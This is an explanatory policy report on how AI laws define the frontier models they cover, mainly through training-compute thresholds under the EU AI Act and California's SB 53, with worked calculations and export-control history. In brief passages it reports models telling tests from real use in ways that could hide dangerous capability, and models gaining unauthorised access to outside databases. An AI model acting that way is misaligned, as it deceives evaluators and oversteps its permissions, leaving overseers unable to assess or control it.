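# Legal triggers for AI rules when timing, warning signs and developers are unknown

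## What a legal trigger is, and what its drafters do not know

A legal trigger is the condition that makes a legal duty apply. For example, a factory needs a permit once it can emit a certain tonnage of pollution, and a doctor has to notify the authorities once a patient has measles. A trigger set at a particular value of a measured quantity, such as tonnage, is a threshold. A trigger can also be an event, an official decision that names a particular company (designation), or simply the release of a product, which in some trades obliges the maker to register it.

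Laws on advanced AI need triggers because they apply to only a handful of the many AI models in existence. They usually target frontier models, which are general-purpose models (able to write, program, answer questions and do much else) among the most capable of their time. California, New York and Illinois have enacted such laws, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as oversight through transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Most drafters so far have identified frontier models by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and several American texts set one at 10^26.

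### The parts of a trigger

Arguments about triggers tend to be arguments about the number, but the number is only one part of seven. A dull example shows the rest. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, a study that California's governor requested, mention a rule of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) that partially exempts businesses with at most ten employees from keeping injury logs. Taken apart, it looks like this:

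| Part | In the injury-log rule |
|---|---|
| Quantity observed | The company's peak number of employees in the last calendar year |
| Line | More than ten |
| Person bound | The employer |
| Moment the duty starts | The calendar year after the one in which headcount passed ten |
| Duty | Keep a log of work-related injuries and illnesses |
| Procedure for changing the line | OSHA amends its own regulation, after public notice and comment |
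| Way out | A full calendar year with never more than ten employees |

Employers can count their own staff, and a headcount of ten means the same today as it did thirty years ago. The exemption is also only partial. Even the smallest firm must report a death at work, and the authorities can write to an exempt firm and require it to keep records. An event or an individual letter can therefore trigger duties for a firm that the headcount exempts.

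Nearly every part of a trigger is harder to get right for AI. When the trigger fires matters a great deal, because a duty to test a model before release is worth little if the trigger fires after release. How a model stops being covered also matters, because a frontier model of 2024 is an ordinary model by late 2026, and a fixed threshold with no exit binds more ordinary models every year.

### How a model is made

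The quantities a regulator could observe depend on how developers build models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages. In pretraining, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound and adjusts its weights, the internal numbers that determine its output. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

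The developer then fine-tunes the model by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of material, such as radiological images. Another kind of later training is reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The judgement can come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code runs.

Distillation is a shortcut in which a "student" model learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher". According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples, and the Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly spent about $10,000 on fine-tuning one of its models with outputs from another (pretraining cost far more). Distillation spreads capabilities that frontier models already have, but it cannot by itself advance the frontier because it needs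 a teacher.

Developers also keep fine-tuning models after release, so capability accumulates over successive rounds. They can let a finished model compute for longer before it answers, or add software that lets it plan and use tools. Since the start of 2025, capability gains have come increasingly from training after pretraining and from computation at the time of use. Pretraining is one large, expensive event that somebody could notice, but much of the later work is cheap and repeatable, and people outside the developer can do it with an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify).

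### When, by what sign, and by whom

Nobody knows when dangerous capability will arrive. Bommasani and colleagues report that experts disagree on whether progress in the coming years will be slow, rapid or extremely rapid, with partial evidence for each view. Some think large-scale harm is decades away, and others think it could come within months. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, say that estimates of the timeline differ by orders of magnitude. They also point out that the UK's National Security Risk Assessment depends on forecasts and so excludes the novel and uncertain risks that advanced AI poses. It leaves out emerging risks more than two years away or below a likelihood of 1 in 100,000 years.

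A trigger partly addresses the problem of unknown timing. Mengesha and colleagues describe "if-then commitments", in which a developer says in advance which dangerous capabilities will require which safety measures, without setting a date. Tests then determine when the measures apply, so nobody has to predict the year.

The drafters' second unknown is which sign will warn of the danger. It might be a poor result on a capability evaluation (a test of what a model can do, such as help with a cyberattack), or an accident, or there might be no sign before the harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably and that tests before release do not reliably predict behaviour in real use. Models also now more often distinguish tests from real use, which could hide a dangerous capability from the testers. Planners can also expect roughly the right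 disaster but the wrong sign. Mengesha and colleagues point out that influenza topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, yet the preparations failed to anticipate the symptomless spread of COVID-19. Even an agreed kind of sign can lead to dispute instead of action, because developers' published thresholds differ and outsiders have no reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed one.

Some warning signs have already appeared. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law, notes that models have found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. These are warnings about cyberattacks, and we may learn little from them about biological risks or a model slipping from its developer's control.

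The third unknown is who will build the dangerous model. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which should limit the number of possible developers. Distillation increases that number, as does decentralised training, in which developers combine chips in several places instead of using one huge data centre. Outsiders may also know the company but not the model, because they have very little information about systems that developers use only internally.

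People argue most about the first unknown, timing, but it is probably the least troublesome for designing a trigger, because a well-placed trigger can fire next month or in ten years. The other two are probably harder, because a trigger cannot fire on a warning sign its drafters did not choose or bind a developer who does not know the rule exists.

### The price of acting early and of acting late

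The British scholar David Collingridge described the underlying dilemma in 1980. Early in a technology's life, people can still steer it but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow", as he wrote in a book quoted by Genus and Stirling (2018) in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. The California Report adopts the same idea from an earlier edition of the international report, under the name "evidence dilemma". Rules based on thin evidence may turn out useless or unnecessary, but a government that waits for good evidence may be unprepared for a sudden leap in capability.

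Regulators have managed the risks of some technologies well, which would be impossible if the dilemma were literally true. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, finds that they did well with new technologies whose risks ran through familiar mechanisms, such as air pollutants from combustion. They also did well with nuclear power and civil aviation, where the worst accidents are rare and hard to foresee, because capable organisations run the systems, often from few sites, and engineers can build in layers of redundancy. They did worse with newly identified mechanisms of harm and with capabilities that are diffuse, expansive and weakly defined. AI seems to include both kinds of case. Pretraining at a leading company looks rather like nuclear power, with a few large sites and competent operators, while an open-weight model on thousands of private machines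 looks like a diffuse capability.

Collingridge advised keeping options open and preferring decisions that people can later correct. For a trigger, this makes it important to set out how the line can be changed and how a duty, once triggered, can end. It also favors duties that do little harm if imposed too early. Disclosure would waste some paperwork, but a ban could stop useful work. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues read California's law, SB 53, as an attempt to ease the dilemma by making developers disclose evidence about risks now, so that later rules can be based on it.

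### Misses and false alarms

Every trigger misses some dangerous cases and raises false alarms by covering some harmless ones. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, observes that people differ in how much of each error they will tolerate. Lowering a trigger's threshold generally reduces misses but adds false alarms. To reduce both at once, drafters have to measure something that better separates dangerous cases from harmless ones.

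The right balance between misses and false alarms depends on how much harm each does. Let p be the chance that a given model is dangerous, M the harm from a miss and F the burden of a false alarm. If the duty would prevent the harm, it is worth imposing when p × M exceeds (1 − p) × F, or equivalently when p is greater than F / (F + M). For example, if M is 99 times F, the duty is worth imposing on any model with more than a 1% chance of being dangerous. If the duty would prevent only part of the harm, that chance must be higher to justify it.

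No regulator has real values for p or M, so regulators can't use the formula to calculate a line. It does show why it makes little sense to debate a line without considering the duty it triggers. If the duty is to file a two-page notice, F is tiny, and a low line is justified even with many false alarms. If the duty is to hold back a release for months, F is large, and the same line could be indefensible.

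### Precise rules and open standards

A sign at a bridge can forbid vehicles above 7.5 tonnes, or it can forbid vehicles too heavy for the bridge. Lawyers call the first a rule and the second a standard. Kaplow (1992) compared their costs in *Rules Versus Standards*. Rules usually cost more to create, because somebody has to work out the content in advance, while standards cost more to use, because each person has to guess what the words require and a court has to decide afterwards. So a rule costs less overall when many people apply it many times, and a standard costs less when cases are rare or unlike one another. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to do what the law wants when they can find out cheaply beforehand what it requires.

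Kaplow also separates the choice between rules and standards from the choice between simple and complex law. A rule can have many exceptions, while a standard can be simple. Some of the misses and false alarms that people blame on rules come from simplicity, and a more detailed rule would have fewer of them.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since rescinded, contained elements of both. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that the order's general definition depended largely on high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. For reporting duties, the order set a FLOP threshold to apply until an agency could write a better test. A developer could apply that threshold before training began, whereas the general definition required a judgment about a model that might not exist yet.

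Compute efficiency, the capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute, keeps improving, so a fixed FLOP threshold misses increasingly capable models. A "serious risk" standard does not become outdated in this way, though it never becomes easy to interpret.

Kaplow's first consideration seems to favor standards for frontier AI, because there are few developers and the models change constantly. Unknown developers are a reason to prefer rules, however. A company that has never spoken to a regulator can count its own FLOP, but it would need a lawyer and a testing laboratory to learn whether a phrase like "serious risk" covers it, and it might not think to ask.

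### What the California Report makes of thresholds

The California Report, by Bommasani and colleagues, acknowledges that most risks vary continuously, while a threshold splits them into two categories. A model just under the threshold is hardly safer than one just over it, yet only the developer of the second has legal duties. Thresholds also tend to be based on what is easy to measure rather than what is dangerous. The report still defends them as imperfect but necessary, and sorts them into four kinds.

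Developer-level thresholds are based on a property of the company, such as headcount in the ten-employee rule. Cost-level thresholds are based on what goes into the product. The California Report puts training compute in this group, along with the Clean Air Act's permits for plants that can emit 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year, depending on the type of plant. Model-level thresholds are based on a test of the product itself, as in the American law that limits lead in children's products to 100 parts per million. Impact-level thresholds are based on the product's reach, as in the EU's extra duties for online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users there.

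The advice to drafters is to start from the law's purpose, so a law aimed at misuse of a dangerous capability should test for that capability. Drafters should then check when the quantity the trigger uses first becomes known, how hard it is to measure, and whether an outsider can verify it. Outside verification matters in practice. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier New York AI rule that let companies alone decide whether they were covered, which led to widespread "null compliance."

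Measures closer to the harm become available later. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but test results require a model, and impact shows only after release. Bommasani and colleagues do not resolve this problem. They warn against generic company-size thresholds, partly because DeepSeek showed that a small company can build an influential model. They would use training compute, if at all, as an easy first filter, and they call risk evaluations and measured impact promising but not yet practical.

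### Four test cases

The California Report covers two difficult cases, models that others derive from an existing one and development that never stops, only in a footnote, though it calls them essential to address. Any legal trigger for AI should account for both.

- **Case A.** A known company trains its leading model with less compute than the threshold. The regulator knows whom to ask, but a FLOP count gives it no legal ground for asking.
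- **Case B.** A company the regulator has never heard of produces a capable model, perhaps by distillation. The model may be well over the line in law, and nobody in government knows there is anything to measure.
- **Case C.** Many people improve an open-weight model in small steps. One group fine-tunes it for programming, another builds tools around it, a third distils the result into something that runs on a laptop. No contributor does enough to cross a line, and it is unclear who counts as the developer of the whole.
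- **Case D.** A known company improves a model by many small updates, none of which looks like a new model. The company has all the records a regulator could want. What is missing is an obvious moment for the duty to start.

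## Thresholds on the computation used in training

Most frontier AI laws use training compute as their trigger, partly because a developer can work it out on paper before training starts. The usual estimate for a language model is one line:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the short pieces of text, often a word or part of one, that it learns from. The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Predicting the token takes about two (a multiplication and an addition), and then working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

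OpenAI trained GPT-3, a 2020 model with 175 billion parameters, on about 300 billion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11), or 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. That is about a thirtieth of the EU's threshold and a three-hundredth of the American one. To reach 10^26 FLOP, a developer could train a model with a trillion parameters on about 17 trillion tokens. Many recent models activate only some of their parameters for each token, and for those models the formula uses the number of active parameters.

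Someone who knows how many chips a company ran, for how long and how busy they were can estimate the computation used in training and check the company's figure without seeing the model. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, 53,000 chips would take ten weeks to reach 10^26 FLOP. Real chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so a developer would need perhaps two or three times as many to finish in ten weeks.

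### What the laws count

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. While the presumption holds, the provider has to notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from attack. The provider can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, as the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* explains.

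This can correct the threshold when it covers a model it shouldn't, but not when it misses one it should cover. The provider of a model above the threshold can argue for an exemption, and the argument should get easier as the model ages and more capable ones appear. No presumption applies to models below the threshold, so the Commission would have to designate them on its own initiative.

The American state laws give developers no way to rebut the classification. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the California statute, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. (A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks.) A foundation model above that threshold is legally a frontier model even if it turns out to be mediocre.

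Unlike SB 53, New York's RAISE Act originally applied only to models whose training compute cost at least $100 million, and it also covered models distilled from larger ones. According to the Center for Data Innovation, amendments in March 2026 removed both provisions and adopted California's language. Illinois's SB 315 and a discussion draft of a federal bill, the Great American AI Act, also match California's language.

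| Law | Line | Effect of crossing it | What goes into the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk, open to rebuttal | Pretraining, generating synthetic data, fine-tuning and other enhancement before release |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | The model is a frontier model | The original run plus the developer's later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications |
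| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10^26 operations | As in California | As in California |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 operations | As in California | As in California |

The EU's list, from Recital 111 of the AI Act, covers only work "prior to deployment". SB 53 has no such cut-off, so later training adds to the total. If a company trains a model with 7 × 10^25 FLOP and extends it the next year with another 4 × 10^25, the total passes 10^26 and the extended model is a frontier model in California. An equally good model trained from scratch with 8 × 10^25 FLOP would not be a frontier model.

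The result is different when someone other than the original developer fine-tunes a model. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who trains a frontier model and has personally used, or intends to use, enough compute to cross the threshold. A start-up that downloads a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and trains it a little further therefore has a frontier model but does not seem to be a frontier developer. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, had a separate threshold for fine-tuning. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, a covered model would have become a distinct covered model once someone had fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

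Models are not known to become dangerous at either threshold. When President Biden's executive order introduced the 10^26 threshold in 2023, no model on the market had reached it. Grok 3 was the first to do so, in February 2025. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) write in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that no machine learning research identifies models above 10^26 as especially likely to be catastrophic. Supporters of SB 1047 mostly defended the figure as a rough way to capture the generation of models after GPT-4.

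### Why drafters chose compute

Heim and Koessler made an early and careful case for compute thresholds, based on scaling laws. These are observed relationships between a model's training compute and its loss, the amount of error in its predictions. As developers add compute, with data and parameters to match, loss falls along a smooth curve. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm if someone misuses them or they malfunction.

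The amount of computation used in training predicts roughly how good a model will be, but it predicts much less reliably which particular abilities the model will have. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recounts that while OpenAI was developing GPT-3, the early models scored close to zero on a test of arithmetic, then performance jumped well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps come from scoring answers as simply right or wrong, but for many dangerous tasks, whether the answer is right is what matters.

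The practical advantages of compute thresholds are stronger. A developer knows before training how much computation it will use, so a duty to plan or notify can start when it is most useful. Outsiders such as cloud companies can verify the amount from records of chip use without learning trade secrets. Training also costs more as compute increases. A university group or small firm can't cross 10^26 FLOP by accident, because it would need tens of thousands of chips, so the threshold exempts most small developers without a separate rule about size.

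Heim and Koessler add that the measure is hard to evade, since a developer who cuts compute to stay under a threshold generally gets a weaker model. They acknowledge that better algorithms reduce the compute a given capability needs, but regard this as gradual progress rather than evasion. That distinction is fair to developers but makes little difference to the regulator, because a dangerous model falls outside the law either way.

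Heim and Koessler also want the threshold to serve only as an "initial filter" that brings a model to the regulator's attention and requires its developer to test it. The precautions the developer has to take would then depend on capability evaluations and other closer measures. Crossing the threshold could trigger a precaution, but they think the developer should be able to drop it if tests show that the model does not need it. Criticism of compute as a measure of danger therefore doesn't refute their proposal. It would be a more serious problem if the threshold missed the most capable models.

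### Disputes over the count

There is no agreed way to count the computation used in training, which a threshold requires. Most published estimates cover only the final pretraining run, and Heim and Koessler recommend that regulators also count only that run. They reason that researchers derived the scaling laws from pretraining, and that fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the computation (14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of). They also argue that people fine-tune models too often for constant re-measurement to be practical.

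The point about size has become less convincing. By mid-2025, industry observers told Ball and Ramakrishnan that training after pretraining took 10 to 20% of a model's total compute, and many expected the share to rise. In 2024, Heim and Koessler had already cited estimates that such enhancements can improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20 would. Counting only pretraining leaves out the stage that now produces much of the improvement, so the EU and California were probably right to include later training. But they still face the practical problem. Fine-tuning a GPT-3-sized model on a billion tokens takes about 10^21 FLOP, a third of a percent of the original run, and a developer may do this hundreds of times along different branches.

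Ball and Ramakrishnan list several further disputes, including whether to count the computation used to generate synthetic data, which is training material produced by another model. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so a model with a trillion active parameters uses about 10^25 FLOP to write five trillion tokens. If that computation counts, a model with a final training run of 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP passes the 10^26 threshold; otherwise it stays below. The EU's recital explicitly includes synthetic data generation. SB 53's list does not mention it, and a company could reasonably argue that writing the training material is not part of "the original training run".

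Large training runs often break down, and the developer restarts them from a saved copy. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the repeated work counts twice, and whether compute spent on an experimental technique counts if the technique achieved nothing. Wasted operations should not count if the threshold is meant to predict capability, because they contributed nothing to the model, but they should count if it is meant to find companies with large resources. Neither the EU recital nor SB 53's definition expressly settles the question.

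The hardest dispute is about models that keep learning after release. If a model adjusts its weights while people use it, running it also trains it. Running a popular model over its lifetime can take several orders of magnitude more compute than training it, so nearly every successful model of this kind would eventually cross any threshold. The EU's count ends at release, which avoids this problem but leaves out whatever the model learns in use. SB 53's phrase "other material modifications" might include such learning, and a court would have to decide how much learning counts as material.

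Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a developer that uses a covered model to discover a much more efficient design, then trains a new model on that design with too little compute to cross the threshold. None of the four laws has a rule that clearly settles whether the new model should count as covered because a covered model helped to invent it. This scenario is no longer remote, because AI now does a growing share of research at the leading laboratories.

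Ball and Ramakrishnan say that all these questions can be answered. They worry that states will answer them differently, that companies will choose the interpretation that keeps them just below the threshold, and that regulators will use scarce staff to check calculations. In 2024 Heim and Koessler could reply that the computation used in leading training runs was growing about fourfold a year, so the exact method of counting hardly mattered. A model 10% under the threshold by one method would be followed within months by one far over it by any method. That reply depends on leading models continuing to grow past the threshold, which is now in doubt.

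### Computation when a model answers

Reasoning models work through intermediate steps before they answer, and they generally do better when they can use more computation for those steps. Training compute does not include this computation. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from September 2024 that outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and programming. Its successor, o3-mini, matched the full-size o1 in those fields only a few months after o1's release. OpenAI had not published the training compute of either small model, but neither is likely to have reached 10^26 FLOP.

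*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the EU's AI Act, the rescinded American executive order and Britain's emerging code of practice, and found that none attaches any duty to the computation a model uses when answering. In the paper's hypothetical example, a capability takes 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass. A developer might get the same capability from 10^24 FLOP of training by letting the model reason for longer or try many times and keep the best answer. That hundredfold reduction would put the second model well below even the EU's threshold.

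Counting the computation used to answer questions toward the threshold would create new problems. The total over all users mostly measures how popular a model is, so a harmless homework helper with 100 million users would score very high. The amount per question measures capability better, but the user often chooses it, so the same model could be below the threshold in one use and above it in the next. Developers have some reason not to save on training by using more computation later, because they would have to pay for the extra computation with every answer. That expense matters for a mass-market product, but it would hardly deter someone who needs a model to find one serious software vulnerability.

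### How quickly a fixed line goes out of date

Even if everyone agreed on the count, improving compute efficiency would change what the number means. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built a common scale from many capability tests, which lets them compare models that never took the same test. From it they estimate that efficiency rises about sixfold a year. If a capability needs C operations today, then after t years it needs

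C × 6^(−t)

If the computation needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP now would take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and less than 10^25 after about 15 months (log 10 / log 6 ≈ 1.29 years). A new model with today's frontier capability would then be below both the EU's and California's thresholds.

The answer depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites earlier research which found that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, or increasing it about 2.5-fold a year.

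| Time from now | Compute needed at sixfold a year | Compute needed at a doubling every nine months |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 year | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4.0 × 10^25 |
| 2 years | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| 3 years | 4.6 × 10^23 | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| Falls below 10^25 after | About 15 months | About 30 months |

A legislature that revisits its law every two years could roughly keep up with the slower rate, but at the faster rate, developers could reach the capability with less than a thirtieth of the original compute by the first review.

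The sixfold figure may overstate the danger from small developers. Many improvements work best in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to illustrate this, with one technique making a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient but a run of 10^20 FLOP only 1.1 times as efficient. A rate of improvement that researchers measure on leading models would then exaggerate what a developer with few chips can do. The effect is probably slight between 10^26 and 10^25 FLOP, since both are very large runs, and much greater several orders of magnitude further down. Outsiders also have to learn the techniques before they can use them, and companies keep many of them secret.

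Chips are getting cheaper and companies are spending more on them, so the number of models above any fixed threshold is growing. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, forecasts that about 30 notable models will have passed 10^26 FLOP by 2027, and more than 200 by 2030. It warns that its counts are likely to be too low once a threshold falls well behind the frontier, because developers publish less about ordinary models and its list of notable models omits many of them. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's lower threshold by the end of 2028.

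More efficient training makes dangerous capability possible with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold, but the growing number of ordinary models above it is a reason to raise it. Changing the threshold cannot fix both problems, so whoever has the power to revise it would need to add another test.

### Leading models below the line

The most capable models are not always above the compute threshold. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed on December 4, 2026 that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. He wrote that better algorithms had accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years, and that public estimates of the models' training compute had typically been too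 high.

Anthropic's figure seems to include later training, the omission of which would have made the disclosure less important for SB 53. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a clarification on Twitter that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov notes that "most" leaves room for exceptions. He thinks Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26 operations, and that several versions of the smaller Opus used less.

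Nesov's reply also suggests that training compute is hard to estimate from outside. He had earlier guessed 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the Opus 4 models, using assumptions about chips, prices and how busy the hardware was. He now thinks that several of them fell below 10^26, which would make his guess at least three times too high for those models. Part of the difficulty is that chips can perform 8-bit operations much faster than 16-bit ones, so the same chip time can correspond to quite different operation counts, and SB 53 counts every operation equally whatever its precision. Heim and Koessler's claim that outsiders can verify compute still holds for an auditor with the company's records, but not for someone who has to infer the number from prices and product announcements.

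Given the disclosure, Epoch AI's forecast may be too high if it starts from outsiders' overestimates of the compute used to train leading models. A larger problem would remain even if the forecast were exactly right, because thirty models could be above 10^26 FLOP in 2027 while some of the best models in the world are below it. An inefficient company can use 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train a second-rate model, while an efficient one uses 8 × 10^25 to train a leading one. The threshold then covers the weaker model and misses the stronger one, and no other compute threshold could cover only the stronger model, since it used less compute.

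One company's figures for one year don't show that compute has stopped mattering. Kaplan himself still calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A company that finds a more efficient method can also use it in a larger run, so future leading models may again be trained with far more than 10^26 operations. But a law also has to work in the years between such runs.

### Which duties remain under SB 53

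Suppose a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue, the level at which SB 53's stricter duties begin, trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP last year. This year it trains a better one from scratch with 8 × 10^25. The company is still a frontier developer, because the definition covers anyone who "has trained" a frontier model and sets no time limit. But the new model is not a frontier model, so most of the statute's duties, which apply model by model, do not cover it.

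| Duty in SB 53 | For the new, better model | For the company |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework, and review it yearly | The framework need not cover it | Continues for its frontier models |
| Publish a transparency report by the time of release | No duty | Continues for any new or substantially modified frontier model |
| Summarise catastrophic-risk assessments in that report | No duty | As above |
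| Send the state regular summaries of risk from internal use | No duty | Continues for its frontier models |
| Report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | Voluntary | Continues for its frontier models |
| Make no materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Probably no duty | Continues for its frontier models |
| Make no materially misleading statement about following its framework | Only if the framework covers the model | Continues |

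The entry is marked "probably" because SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a risk from a frontier developer's work with a *frontier model*. A false assurance about the new model would therefore seem to fall outside the ban, though other laws on deception might still apply. Section 22757.13 encourages but explicitly does not require developers to report critical safety incidents involving foundation models that are not frontier models.

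The company would therefore have to publish and follow precautions for last year's weaker model, but would not have to tell the state anything about this year's stronger one. A company with a safety framework would probably apply it to its best model anyway, for the sake of its reputation and its customers. But the legislature passed SB 53 because it found voluntary reporting inconsistent and insufficient, so relying on companies to act voluntarily here defeats much of the law's purpose.

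A company that has never crossed the 10^26 threshold is not a frontier developer, whatever its model can do, so none of these duties applies to it. California may close part of this gap. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations in November for baseline standards that would apply to all AI companies, and for independent testing during training, development and deployment. These are only recommendations so far, and the law still uses the 10^26 definition.

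### A known company below the line

In case A, a known company trains its leading model with less compute than the threshold. Anthropic's disclosure shows that this already happens. The American threshold fails in this case because SB 53 gives the regulator no right to a risk assessment of that model, even though the regulator knows the company and may receive its safety framework. Arguing that compute used for synthetic data or failed runs should count might bring a model at 9.5 × 10^25 operations over the threshold, but not one at 3 × 10^25.

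The EU's threshold works better for now. A model at 8 × 10^25 FLOP is eight times over it, so the presumption applies without anyone having to prove that the model is dangerous. The lower threshold covers many more harmless models, but their providers can rebut the presumption. At the sixfold rate, though, lowering the threshold tenfold gains only about 15 months, and each further factor of ten gains another 15 while covering far more developers. A threshold that low is easiest to defend if it triggers only light duties, such as sending a notice and running some tests, which is close to what Heim and Koessler proposed.

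### A company nobody has heard of

Case B is a capable model from a company unknown to the regulator. A compute threshold still has the usual advantage of a rule over an open standard, because an honest company that knows about the law can apply the formula above to itself and will get a clear answer in most cases.

Regulators are not automatically told when a training run crosses a compute threshold. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the leading laboratories together probably held less than half of the world's AI compute. A run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 5,300 A100 chips ten weeks at full speed, or fewer of the newer chips. Many organisations outside the well-known laboratories could own or rent that much computing power, and some of them will never have dealt with an AI regulator. Cloud companies could see such a run on their own machines, but none of the thresholds by itself requires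 them to report it.

If the unknown company distils its model from a stronger one, the threshold probably does not apply, because training the distilled model can take a tiny fraction of the compute used to train the stronger one. The EU's count would add the compute used to generate the stronger model's outputs, but the total will usually still be far below 10^25 operations. New York's original text would have covered some distilled models however much compute they used, but the amendments of March 2026 dropped this coverage to match California's law.

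An unknown company that uses more than 10^26 operations to train a model could obey SB 53 and still tell the state little about the model's dangers if its revenue is below $500 million. It would have to report critical safety incidents and refrain from misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Before release, it would also have to publish what an analysis by the California State Assembly calls a high-level transparency report. This must give the company's website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, languages, types of output and intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. It need not include any assessment of what the model could do if misused. The legislature knew of this gap when it passed the law. It stated in the opening findings of SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that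 California may then need further legislation.

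## How a threshold in law is changed when it goes out of date

The United States spent the 1990s and 2000s revising a legal threshold based on computing power. Companies needed a license to export a fast computer, because the buyer could use it to simulate nuclear tests as well as to forecast the weather. Officials measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), which they calculated from the machine's specifications instead of timing the machine on a real task.

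### Ten years of rising export limits

*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for the US Congress, gives the successive limits. From 1996, the limits depended on the destination. Companies could sell to close allies without a license but could sell almost nothing to countries such as Iran and North Korea. From that year on, the table shows the limits for a middle group, Tier 3, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan.

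| Date | License needed above |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS |
| 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS |
| January 1996 | 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian ones |
| July 1999 (announced) | 6,500 for military buyers, 12,300 for civilian ones |
| February 2000 (announced) | 20,000 for civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 (announced) | 190,000 |
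| February 2006 (announced) | 0.75 weighted teraflops, a new measure |

The limit rose nearly a thousandfold in ten years, or about one doubling a year. It had to rise because ordinary machines kept reaching it. By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so the civilian limit of 1996 would have covered many of them. The rise to 190,000 MTOPS reportedly followed the launch of Intel's Itanium chip, because a popular server with 32 of those chips ran at about that speed.

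Congress wanted some control over these changes. In November 1997 it passed a defense act for fiscal year 1998 (reprinted in a note to *50 U.S.C. § 4604*). Exporters had to notify the government before sending a Tier 3 country any computer above 2,000 MTOPS, and any of five agencies then had ten days to insist on a license. The president could raise the threshold, but first had to report to Congress on whether other countries sold such computers, what military uses the computers had, and how those uses would affect national security. A new threshold took effect six months after the report. Removing a country from the Tier 3 list took 120 days.

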